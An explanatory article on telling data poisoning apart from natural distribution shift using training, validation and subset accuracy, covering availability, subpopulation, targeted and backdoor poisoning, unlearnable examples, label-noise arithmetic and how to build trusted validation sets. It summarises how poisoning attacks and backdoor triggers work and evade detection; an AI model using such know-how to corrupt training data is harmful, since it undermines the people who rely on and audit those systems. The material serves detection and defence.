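# Diagnosing data poisoning from a model's accuracy: training and validation gaps, and drops on particular subsets

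## How poisoning and distribution shift change a model's scores

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who controls some of them has some control over the behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The report traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and gives three documented cases from outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a threat intelligence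 service, which then misclassified that family.

People running a poisoned model tend to discover the problem through a score that looks wrong. In one pattern, called split divergence, training accuracy stays normal while validation accuracy falls. In another, accuracy falls on one subset of inputs (a class, a region, a data source) although those inputs have not changed. Both patterns can also have non-malicious causes. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, so a non-malicious cause is usually the better first guess.

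### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and testing data, which the European Union's AI Act defines on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. They use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters, and validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that training does not learn. Testing data provide an independent check before the system goes on the market. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's answer matches the label.

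For example, a developer might split 10,000 labelled emails into 8,000 for training a spam filter, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The trained filter correctly classifies 7,760 of the training emails (97%) and 940 of the validation emails (94%). The three-point difference is the generalisation gap. Some gap is normal because the filter was fitted to the training emails and not to the validation emails. A filter with enough capacity could instead memorise all 8,000 training emails (100%) and correctly classify only 810 of the validation emails (81%). This is overfitting, and it can happen without an attacker.

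The gap between training and validation accuracy means little if the validation labels are wrong. The AI Act allows a validation set to be part of the training set, and developers often split a single collection at random to make both. A validation set made in either way contains the same poison as the training data. An investigator therefore wants a trusted set, meaning labelled evaluation data that someone collected and checked independently of the training data.

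Overall accuracy is also an average over subsets, weighted by their size, so accuracy on a small subset can fall sharply without changing the average much. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 validation emails are invoices and the filter gets 47 of them right. A later version gets only 20 right and does as well as before on everything else. Invoice accuracy falls from 94% to 40%, but overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 91.3%.

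### What each kind of poisoning does to the scores

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail from those on which the attacker wants it to work as before. The rise in error on the first set is the target damage, and the rise on the second is the collateral damage. An attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps the collateral damage near zero, so an investigator can expect accuracy to drop on the first set and barely change on the second.

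Availability poisoning aims to make a model fail across all inputs, so that it is too bad to use. Vassilev and colleagues expect ordinary monitoring to catch this, since accuracy, precision and recall all degrade heavily. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, calls the same attack indiscriminate poisoning. That name is slightly too strong, because the damage can be concentrated in one class. One early attack on spam filters worked by causing false positives, so a breakdown by class would have shown the drop in legitimate mail. Some availability attacks also leave every label correct and alter the training items only slightly. When the whole training set is altered this way, researchers call the items unlearnable examples. A model fits them well and then fails on unaltered data.

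Subpopulation poisoning attacks one natural group of inputs, such as the invoices above, and leaves performance on the rest unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack and built working versions for images, text and tables. They place it between availability poisoning and targeted poisoning.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on one or a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. The NIST taxonomy includes subpopulation poisoning in this category, which makes sense for sorting attacks by the attacker's goal but is awkward for interpreting scores, because the two affect scores differently. Subpopulation poisoning carries over to new members of the group, so an attack on invoices will lower accuracy on a fresh sample of invoices. Poisoning that targets a single email can change the score on a 1,000-email validation set by at most 0.1 percentage points, and only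 if the set includes that email.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) define a backdoor attack as one where training on the poisoned data makes the model respond to the trigger but leaves its performance on clean inputs about the same as training on the original data would. A successful attack therefore leaves accuracy on clean validation data roughly normal. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. An evaluation set without the trigger therefore never activates the planted behaviour.

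The taxonomy's fourth category, model poisoning, covers attackers who tamper with the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that can lower accuracy on selected classes by manipulating the randomness in neural network training. The drop resembles the effect of subpopulation poisoning, even though every training record is clean.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Scores also fall when nobody has interfered with anything. Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model's training and the data on which people score or use it. Write X for the input and Y for its right label. P(X) is then how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is given the input. P(X|Y) runs the other way and describes what the members of a class look like. The joint distribution factors in both directions:

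P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector that was trained on clear daytime pictures and is now used in heavy fog. The fog doesn't change the correct label for a truck, but the detector saw few trucks in fog during training.

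Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. It is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, but in January it flags 5% of patients. They prove that under pure label shift, a fixed model gives each answer at the same rate within each true class as before. Its accuracy within each class therefore stays the same, and its overall accuracy can change only because the mix of classes has changed. Suppose the model is right on 99% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.97% at a prevalence of 0.1% and 97.55% at 5%, a drop of 1.4 points with no change in its accuracy on either class.

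Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the correct label for the same input changes. For example, if a company starts counting newsletters as spam, its filter's previous label of "not spam" becomes wrong, even though neither the filter nor the newsletters have changed. DataEval's formula for concept shift has an equals sign where it should have a not-equals sign.

The types of shift can overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, so label shift can also change P(Y|X) when the input does not fully determine the label. According to DataEval's guide, real events often involve all the types at once.

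Natural shift also affects some subsets more than others, so a drop on one subset does not by itself show an attack. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the hypothetical case of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy could fall enough within some group of patients to cause harm, perhaps because the second hospital records certain diseases differently.

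### The three things a score depends on

Measuring accuracy means running a model on inputs and comparing its outputs with labels. If the scoring code works, the result depends on the model (and hence on its training data), the evaluation inputs and the evaluation labels. Poisoning changes the model, and it may also change the evaluation inputs and labels if they come from the same collection as the training data. A shift in the world changes the evaluation data but not the model. In their clinic example, Lipton and colleagues reason that the inputs must have changed, because the model is fixed and its rate of positive predictions has jumped.

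The same reasoning lets a team divide up a drop. Suppose it retrains its spam filter between January and March, and the score falls from 94% on January's emails to 85% on March's. If the team kept the January emails, it can score the new filter on them. Say the result is 88%. Then

85 − 94 = (88 − 94) + (85 − 88)

and six of the nine lost points go with the change of model, three with the change of emails. The division is not unique. Scoring the old filter on the March emails gives another one, and the two can disagree, because the new filter may be weak on precisely the emails that became common. A large first bracket is still strong evidence that something happened in training.

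Methods for explaining performance drops mostly address the second bracket. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and the paper by Singh and colleagues both split it further, into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). Both treat the model as fixed, so neither has a term for the first bracket, which includes the effects of poisoned training data, as well as accidental errors in the new training labels, a bug in the training code or an unlucky random seed.

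Poisoning and distribution shift are harder to tell apart in systems that learn continuously, because the model keeps changing and a shift in the world soon enters its training data. Tay, the Gmail filter and VirusTotal's classifier all updated themselves on newly received material, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that the attackers relied on this. A team running such a system needs dated copies of the model to do the arithmetic above.

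### Why the two explanations look alike

Poisoning makes the training distribution differ from the test distribution. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes poisoning as a violation of the assumption that training data represent the data the model will later receive. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) treats a change to the training data as a change to the distribution that generated them, which creates a mismatch between training and use. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) formally defines the attack as a map from one distribution to another.

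An attacker can produce the same kinds of shift by changing the training data. Relabeling invoices as spam changes P(Y|X) in that data, and the resulting filter is the same as if the company had once treated invoices as spam and later stopped. Adding extra records of one class changes P(Y), and slightly altering items while keeping their labels correct changes P(X). Natural shift comes from changes in the world, while an attack changes the training data. A statistical comparison of the training data with real-world data can show that they differ, but not which of them changed or who changed it.

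Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, make a practical version of this complaint about software that monitors data streams for change. The detectors they reviewed raise an alarm when new data differ from old by more than a threshold, so they mistake a coherent batch of false records for a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoning, which is a deliberate attack on the system, from ordinary noise, such as records mislabelled or badly measured through human error or random processes. This distinction is sound, but it depends on intent, which the dataset doesn't record. Hostile intent also doesn't always mean poisoning. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) deals with attackers who change what they send to a deployed model to get past it, which shifts the distribution of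 its inputs without altering the training set.

How much statistics can reveal about poisoning depends on what the investigator already trusts. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, towards the answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that association. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that no poisoned item is exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping it with a clean item would change the statistics, and it provides a practical test for anyone who holds some clean data. The results are compatible, because having known clean data is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and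 colleagues say a defender needs. Even then, a positive test shows only that the data differ from the clean sample, and an honest batch from a new supplier could differ too.

### Causes and expected symptoms

Vassilev and colleagues leave design and implementation flaws out of their taxonomy because such flaws involve no adversary. An investigator has to consider them as possible causes, along with accidental labeling errors. The entries below follow from the definitions and assume that only one cause is present. Validation accuracy means accuracy on a trusted set, which in the three shift rows consists of recent data.

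| Cause | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Subset accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning with wrong labels | Normal if the model fits the poison, lower if it cannot | Large fall | Falls on most subsets, sometimes on one class more than others |
| Availability poisoning with unlearnable examples | Normal or high | Large fall | Falls on most subsets |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Near normal | Small fall, in proportion to the subset's share | Falls on the attacked subset, holds elsewhere |
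| Targeted poisoning | Normal | Normal | Normal; only the chosen inputs change |
| Backdoor | Normal | Normal | Normal, unless the subset's inputs contain the trigger |
| Covariate shift | Unchanged | Usually falls; can rise if easy inputs become common | Falls where such inputs were rare in training |
| Label shift | Unchanged | Rises or falls with the class mix | Holds within each class; can move in subsets whose class mix changed |
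| Concept shift | Unchanged | Falls | Falls where the right answer changed |
| Honest label error in the training data | Lower, or normal if the model memorises the errors | Little change if errors are few and scattered | Falls where errors cluster |
| Honest label error in the evaluation data | Unchanged | Falls, with the same model | Falls where errors cluster |
| Software fault | Normal if the fault affects only scoring, otherwise unpredictable | Usually falls | Falls on whatever passes through the faulty step, which may be everything |

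## Why the validation data must come from a trusted source

The symptoms listed above depend on the team scoring its model on a trusted validation set. Many teams have only a validation set split at random from the same collection as the training data. If 3% of that collection is poisoned, about 3% of each part will be too. The validation set then contains the same false pattern that the model learned in training, and the model's answers are marked correct when they reproduce it. Training and validation accuracy therefore agree, and the team doesn't see the gap that would appear if the validation data were free of the poison.

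### Unlearnable examples on poisoned and clean data

Unlearnable examples show this most clearly, because the alterations run through the whole collection and any random split will contain them. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained classifiers on altered versions of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, then scored the classifiers on validation images with and without the alterations. Each of the five rows below covers one published method of making the alterations.

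| Method | Accuracy on poisoned validation data | Accuracy on clean validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Random(C) | 100.0% | 10.46% |
| Region-16 | 100.0% | 15.27% |
| Err-min(S) | 99.99% | 10.02% |
| NTGA | 99.98% | 10.10% |
| AR | 99.98% | 13.63% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so these models had learned almost nothing about photographs. In the Random(C) method, every image of a class carries the same faint pattern. The pattern alone identifies the label, so a model can learn the pattern and ignore the frog or ship in the picture. Validation images from the same collection also carry the pattern, but clean images don't.

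A validation score of 99.98% might make an experienced team suspicious. Other attacks give no such hint.

### A poisoned task in continual learning

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, often without keeping the old data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies the data for a single task and never sees the model. They divided CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into six tasks and poisoned the fourth with ordinary image corruption, such as blur, leaving the labels correct. One attack, BASE, corrupted every class in the task. Another, BAIT, corrupted only half of them, so the model could learn to tell classes apart by the blur.

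A team training a model on a new task with poisoned data makes its validation set by splitting that data, so the validation images are poisoned too. Validation accuracy on the poisoned task looked reasonable under every attack, while accuracy on clean test images was much worse. Without poison, the two accuracies were nearly the same. Because the task is new, the team also has no earlier score to compare against, and nobody knows how hard the task should be.

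Only clean test images show the size of the damage. Pawlak and colleagues trained a model with Learning without Forgetting, a standard continual-learning method, and measured its accuracy on the poisoned task immediately after training on that task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 56.3% under BASE and to 45.8% under BAIT. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, it fell from 75.8% to 43.5% under BASE and to 45.2% under BAIT.

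The harm also spread to clean tasks. By the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, accuracy on the tasks before the poisoned one was 43.8% under BAIT, against 62.3% without an attack. In a model trained on all the tasks at once, accuracy on the poisoned classes fell from 95.2% to below 1%, but accuracy on the other classes barely changed. A team that trains in sequence may therefore see accuracy drop on an old subset even though that subset's records are clean.

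Pawlak and colleagues propose a rollback defence that saves the model before each task, measures how far training on the task moves the model's internal activations, and restores the saved copy if the movement exceeds a threshold. With the simplest threshold, it classified 92.3% of tasks correctly for BASE and 86.2% for BAIT, and detected 80% of the BASE attacks and 60% of the BAIT attacks. The defence still needs some trusted data, because the threshold comes from an early task that they assume is clean.

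### How wrong labels distort the score

Both of these attacks corrupt the inputs but not the labels. Wrong labels in a pooled validation set also distort the score, either raising or lowering it.

Let q be the share of validation records with a wrong label. On those records, let r be how often the model repeats the wrong label and t how often it gives the answer that is really right. Each repetition earns credit that the model doesn't deserve, and each right answer loses credit that it does deserve. The other records score properly. Therefore

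measured accuracy = true accuracy + q(r − t)

Take random errors first. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines symmetric noise: with K classes, a label stays as it is with probability 1 − ε and turns into each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). These flips have nothing to do with the model. A model with true accuracy a is therefore right on a share a of the flipped records as well, and when it is wrong it hits the flipped label once in K − 1 times. This gives

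measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

With a = 0.90, ε = 0.10 and K = 10, the score is 0.81 + 0.001, or 81.1%, about nine points below the model's true accuracy. This error is manageable because a team that knows ε can solve the equation for a, and a real fall in accuracy still lowers the score. If true accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the score drops from 81.1% to 72.2%.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test split of HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the better one. An AI model used as a judge confirmed 191 errors among 450 suspicious pairs. Removing those pairs raised one model's accuracy on the split from 68.45% to 69.19%.

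Systematic errors behave differently. Suppose an attacker has relabelled two thirds of the invoices in the spam filter's collection as spam, and the filter learns to classify every invoice as spam. On a pooled validation set, it agrees with two thirds of the invoice labels and scores 67%, but its true accuracy on invoices is 0. In the formula, q = 2/3, r = 1 and t = 0. If invoice accuracy used to be 94%, the team sees a fall to 67% and concludes that the filter misclassifies a third of invoices, when it misclassifies all of them. If the attacker had relabelled every invoice, the pooled score would have been 100%.

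Models can learn to repeat wrong labels on records they haven't seen when the errors follow a pattern. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 502,310 product titles from the shopping site Allegro. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category, and experts had established the right one. Classifiers trained with these errors repeated the wrong label on mislabelled validation items up to 70% of the time. At q = 0.15, as much as 10.5 points of validation accuracy would then come from wrong answers counted as correct. When the researchers substituted random flips for the real errors, the models almost never repeated the wrong label. Safety shoes, for example, are frequently listed under derby shoes or ankle boots, so a model can learn that mistake as a rule. Real errors also lowered accuracy more than random flips did. A standard classifier scored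 74.9% on clean test items after clean training, 72.0% after training with random flips and 63.7% after training with the real errors.

No attacker was involved at Allegro, so undeserved credit in a pooled score is not a sign of poisoning. It can also be large. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published score on the benchmark is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same share of errors, a model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must repeat at least about 89% of the wrong ones, and its true accuracy can be no higher than about 91%.

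Noisy validation data can reasonably be used to choose between models under some kinds of noise, but it doesn't show an investigator how often a model is right. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that accuracy on noisy held-out records is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the noisy distribution, which is true, but the investigator needs accuracy against the correct labels. The paper also defends using small noisy sets to choose between models. Whether that works depends on the kind of noise. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform random flips guarantee that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. In its example with 42% of labels flipped between pairs of classes, noisy validation picked a decision tree with accuracy 18% below the best available.

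Noisy validation labels can also favour the worse of two good candidates. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% wrong labels in both training and validation, where the errors depended on the image. On the noisy validation labels, the first classifier scored 46.5% and the second 45.9%, but on clean labels the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. The random-flip formula would have given noisy scores of 41.0% and 43.3%. Both models evidently scored higher than that because they repeated some of the wrong labels, and the worse model gained more from doing so.

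### Building a trusted set

The first requirement is that the validation data should be collected independently, through a route that no supplier of the training data controls. A second public dataset may not qualify, because benchmarks are often built from older ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traces errors in language-model benchmarks to older datasets whose labels had been copied unchanged.

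Data from a single source can also contain an accidental clue to the labels. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from tobacco litigation, and 92% of them carry identification codes from the lawsuits. Larson and Leach found that a classifier given only features of the codes reached 69% accuracy over 16 categories, and that a leading model lost 11 points when they removed the codes. Some image-only models lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources. A model may therefore score well below its pooled accuracy on an independent set even without poisoning. The team should measure a baseline when it builds the set, preferably with a model from before the suspect data arrived, and compare later scores with that baseline.

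Next, the team removes near-duplicates of training records from the validation set, because a model can answer them from memory. It makes sense to do this before paying anyone to label them. Larson and Leach found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data for 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages. The rate was nearly the same for validation pages, which suggests the copies entered when someone assembled the collection. An exact-match search is not enough for scanned pages, since two scans of the same letter produce different files.

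People should then label what remains without seeing the supplied label, because a labeller who sees "invoice" beside a plausible page can simply agree. Every disagreement with the supplied label is a case to check. The labellers need written definitions of the categories. RVL-CDIP's original release had none, and Larson and Leach measured error rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. For ambiguous items, Bernhardt and colleagues collect further opinions until one label has a majority.

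Careful labelling cannot make up for a compromised source. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 professional inspectors sets of 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had changed only the labels, but missed over 86% when the attacker had changed only the images. Random guessing would have missed about 90%. The inspectors also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. Hiding the labels from the inspectors would not have helped them find the altered images, because those labels were correct.

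An AI model is not a safe replacement for the human labeller either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared automated judges with a human annotator on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and the judges missed almost all the label errors that the annotator found. Its results are also a reason to sample evaluation items regardless of whether models get them right. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models tend to fail on, an estimated 36% of the labels were wrong, based on human checks, and some of those images had looked hard only because they were mislabelled.

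The validation set needs enough cases in every subset that matters. With fifty invoice emails, a team can detect a fall in accuracy from 94% to 40%, but a fall from 94% to 90% is only two more errors, which could easily be chance. The team can sample rare groups more heavily, then reweight the groups when it calculates overall accuracy.

How clean the validation set must be depends on its use. When it is used to measure accuracy, one bad item in 100 can change the score by at most one percentage point. Tools that use clean examples as a reference for finding poison are far more sensitive to contamination. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean ones, but only 3.11% after they slipped one poisoned image into that set.

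There is no agreed size for a trusted reference set. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list defences that assume 100 verified images, others that assume 1,000, and one that assumes a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. In their experiments, the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than the number. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* leaves the theoretical minimum size an open question.

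Few people should have access to the trusted validation set. Data suppliers should never see it, and the training pipeline should have no permission to read it. Developers also need a separate validation set for everyday tuning, because choosing among hundreds of models by their score on one set gradually overfits the selection to that set. A log of every change protects against someone "correcting" a label to match the model's prediction.

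Finally, the set should have a frozen part and a current part. The frozen part keeps the same items and labels, while the team refreshes the current part from recent inputs and labels them by the same procedure. The two parts can then be compared like the January and March emails earlier. Freezing risks leaving label errors in place. Land observes that people rarely revisit benchmark labels after release and keep treating them as the truth. When the team finds an error in the frozen part, it should keep the old version, correct the label and rescore the earlier models. Otherwise, the correction itself will look like a change in accuracy.

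### When no trusted set exists

A team with several suppliers can train a model on each supplier's data and test it on the others'. If models trained on A and B score about 90% on each other's records, but a model trained on C scores 96% on C and 60% on A and B, then C's data differs from the others' in some way. If C supplied unlearnable examples, the gap would be even larger, since the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' models fell almost to chance on clean images.

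This comparison misses poison that every supplier inherited from a common source. It also can't check a subset that only one supplier covers, and with only two suppliers it can't show which one is at fault. It also raises false alarms, since C may differ from the others only because it serves another country.

Zeng and colleagues' method, META-SIFT, applies the same idea without needing to know the suppliers. It looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, then keeps items from the larger part as clean. In their tests, it selected clean images with 100% precision under a wide range of attacks. The method assumes that clean records outnumber poisoned ones, so it doesn't work when an attacker has altered the whole collection. For that case, Zhu and colleagues have a test that uses very simple models and needs no clean images.

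The other main substitute is to have people relabel a random sample of the pooled data without seeing the supplied labels. This estimates q and the model's accuracy against better labels, and in the invoice example it would reveal the true accuracy of 0 if the sample held enough invoices. The sample can easily miss a small attack. If 0.1% of the records are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains none of them 61% of the time. Relabelling also leaves altered inputs in place. A relabelled sample of unlearnable examples would still give a score near 100%, because the labels were already right.

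Choosing which records to relabel corrects more errors on the same budget. Bernhardt and colleagues ranked images by how much a trained model's prediction differed from the label, minus a penalty for ambiguous images, and corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as with random selection. But a model that has fully learned an attacker's rule predicts the attacker's labels, so the ranking puts those records last. The selected records are also not a representative sample, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in the rest.

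Automatic tools for finding wrong labels also make mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), the score ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 99.3% of the time on CIFAR-100 when labels were flipped at random, but 91.2% of the time when the errors came from human annotators. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) automatically builds a validation set from noisy data that is meant to be clean. With 80% of the labels flipped at random, 20% to 45% of that set was still noisy late in training.

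## Reading the gap between training and validation accuracy

In this section, validation accuracy means accuracy on a trusted set. The gap between training and validation accuracy doesn't show what caused it. Poisoned data can leave training accuracy normal in two ways. A large model can memorise wrong labels one record at a time. Or, if someone has altered the inputs, the model can rely on an easy cue that predicts the label in the training data but is missing from clean data. The final scores can look the same in both cases, but the training logs usually differ, and each case needs different checks to detect it.

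### Memorising wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard image networks on the result. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with unchanged settings, even though the images no longer held any information about the labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 85.75% on test images.

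An attacker would normally change only some of the labels. Zhang and colleagues covered this case by randomising a growing share of the training labels. The networks fitted every version of the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. Even on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains what this result means for classical learning theory. If the networks could represent only simple rules, random labels would have raised their training error. Training error stayed low, so the networks can also represent complex rules, even though they do well on natural data. Training accuracy can therefore warn of wrong labels only when the model is too limited to fit them.

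A little arithmetic shows how the warning disappears. Let ρ be the share of training labels that are wrong, c the share of correct labels that the model reproduces, and m the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. Then

training accuracy = (1 − ρ)c + ρm

Suppose an attacker flips 800 of the spam filter's 8,000 training labels, so that ρ = 0.10, and the filter fits every correct label. Its training accuracy is 90% if it memorises none of the flipped labels, 95% if it memorises half of them, and 100% if it memorises them all.

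### Models too small to memorise

A network needs capacity and training time to memorise its data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, measured how long simple networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. Training took longer when the network was smaller or there were more examples, and the increase was much larger when part of the data was noise. They point out that a network of fixed size can't memorise all the examples if there are enough of them.

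A model that can't memorise flipped labels has low training accuracy, which can even fall below its validation accuracy. Suppose the spam filter can't memorise the 800 flipped labels and still classifies 94% of emails correctly. Its predictions then match 94% of the unflipped labels and only 6% of the flipped ones, so its training accuracy is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 6% = 85.2%. Its validation accuracy is 94%. Training accuracy well below validation accuracy is unusual, and wrong training labels are one of the first explanations to check.

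In practice, flipped labels usually lower validation accuracy too. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). They trained models on 8,000 images from each dataset, gave a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of those images a random wrong label, and tested the models on 2,000 clean images. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) separate the classes with straight boundaries, while a random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The entries give accuracy on the clean test images.

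| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
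| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

The linear models lost between two and seven points of test accuracy, while the random forest lost at most 0.75 points, or 15 test images. With a single random seed and 2,000 test images, changes as small as the forest's may be due to chance. The linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%.

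Khan and Abusaqer reported test accuracy but not training accuracy, so their results don't show the size of the gap. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression could have had a training accuracy anywhere from about 67% to nearly 100%. The low figure assumes that the model ignored the flips and did no better on its training images than on the test images. It has 7,850 adjustable weights for 8,000 images, so it could have fitted at least some of the flips. The forest is harder to diagnose because fully grown trees usually fit most of their training labels, including the wrong ones. A forest can therefore have near-perfect training accuracy and almost normal validation accuracy with a fifth of its training labels wrong.

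### A false cue in altered inputs

Unlearnable examples have correct labels, so a model has no false labels to memorise. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for what several published methods of making these examples had in common. They trained very simple models to predict each picture's label from only the alterations these methods make to the pictures. A linear model reached 100% training accuracy on the alterations from four of the five attacks and 91.5% on those from the fifth. It reached 49.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

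This explains why networks ignore the contents of the pictures. The alteration is a simpler predictor of the label than the shape of a frog or a ship, so a network learns it early in training. Once this cue gives the right answer on nearly every training picture, the training error is close to zero, and further training does little to make the network use the contents. Yu and colleagues compare this with a known failure that occurs naturally, in which a classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them.

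The alterations might have been easy to classify only as a side effect. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues generated artificial alterations designed only to be easy for a linear model, and these did as much damage as the elaborate published ones. Zhu and colleagues found further evidence by adding alterations meant for one class to clean pictures of another. Across seven methods, the trained networks predicted the alteration's class at least 99.5% of the time and the picture's class less than 0.2% of the time.

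In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that deep networks trained on such data start to behave like linear models, even when the alterations come from older methods that weren't designed to cause this. Their own alterations reduced the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 classes of ImageNet.

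Liu and colleagues report that adding a false cue to only part of a dataset can't reduce test accuracy much, because the network still learns from the unaltered pictures. If validation accuracy is close to chance and the labels are correct, the investigator should look for something that affected almost every record, such as a sole supplier or a shared processing step.

The damage can also depend on the network. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with the Random(C) method, ResNet-18 ended at 11.02% accuracy on clean images and DenseNet-121 at 80.63%. If accuracy rises sharply when a different architecture is trained on the same data, that is a reason to suspect a false cue. There may still be one if accuracy stays low, because the Err-min(S) method kept all five networks they tried near 10%.

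The cue also depends on the task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained models for several tasks at once on altered images and found little harm to tasks such as dividing an image into regions. If a team uses the same images for two tasks and only classification has collapsed, damaged image files are probably not the cause.

### Learning curves

Most teams record accuracy after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. When some labels are wrong, the log typically has two phases. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels first learned patterns that many examples shared, and reached their best validation accuracy before their training accuracy was high. The networks then fitted the wrong labels, and validation accuracy fell.

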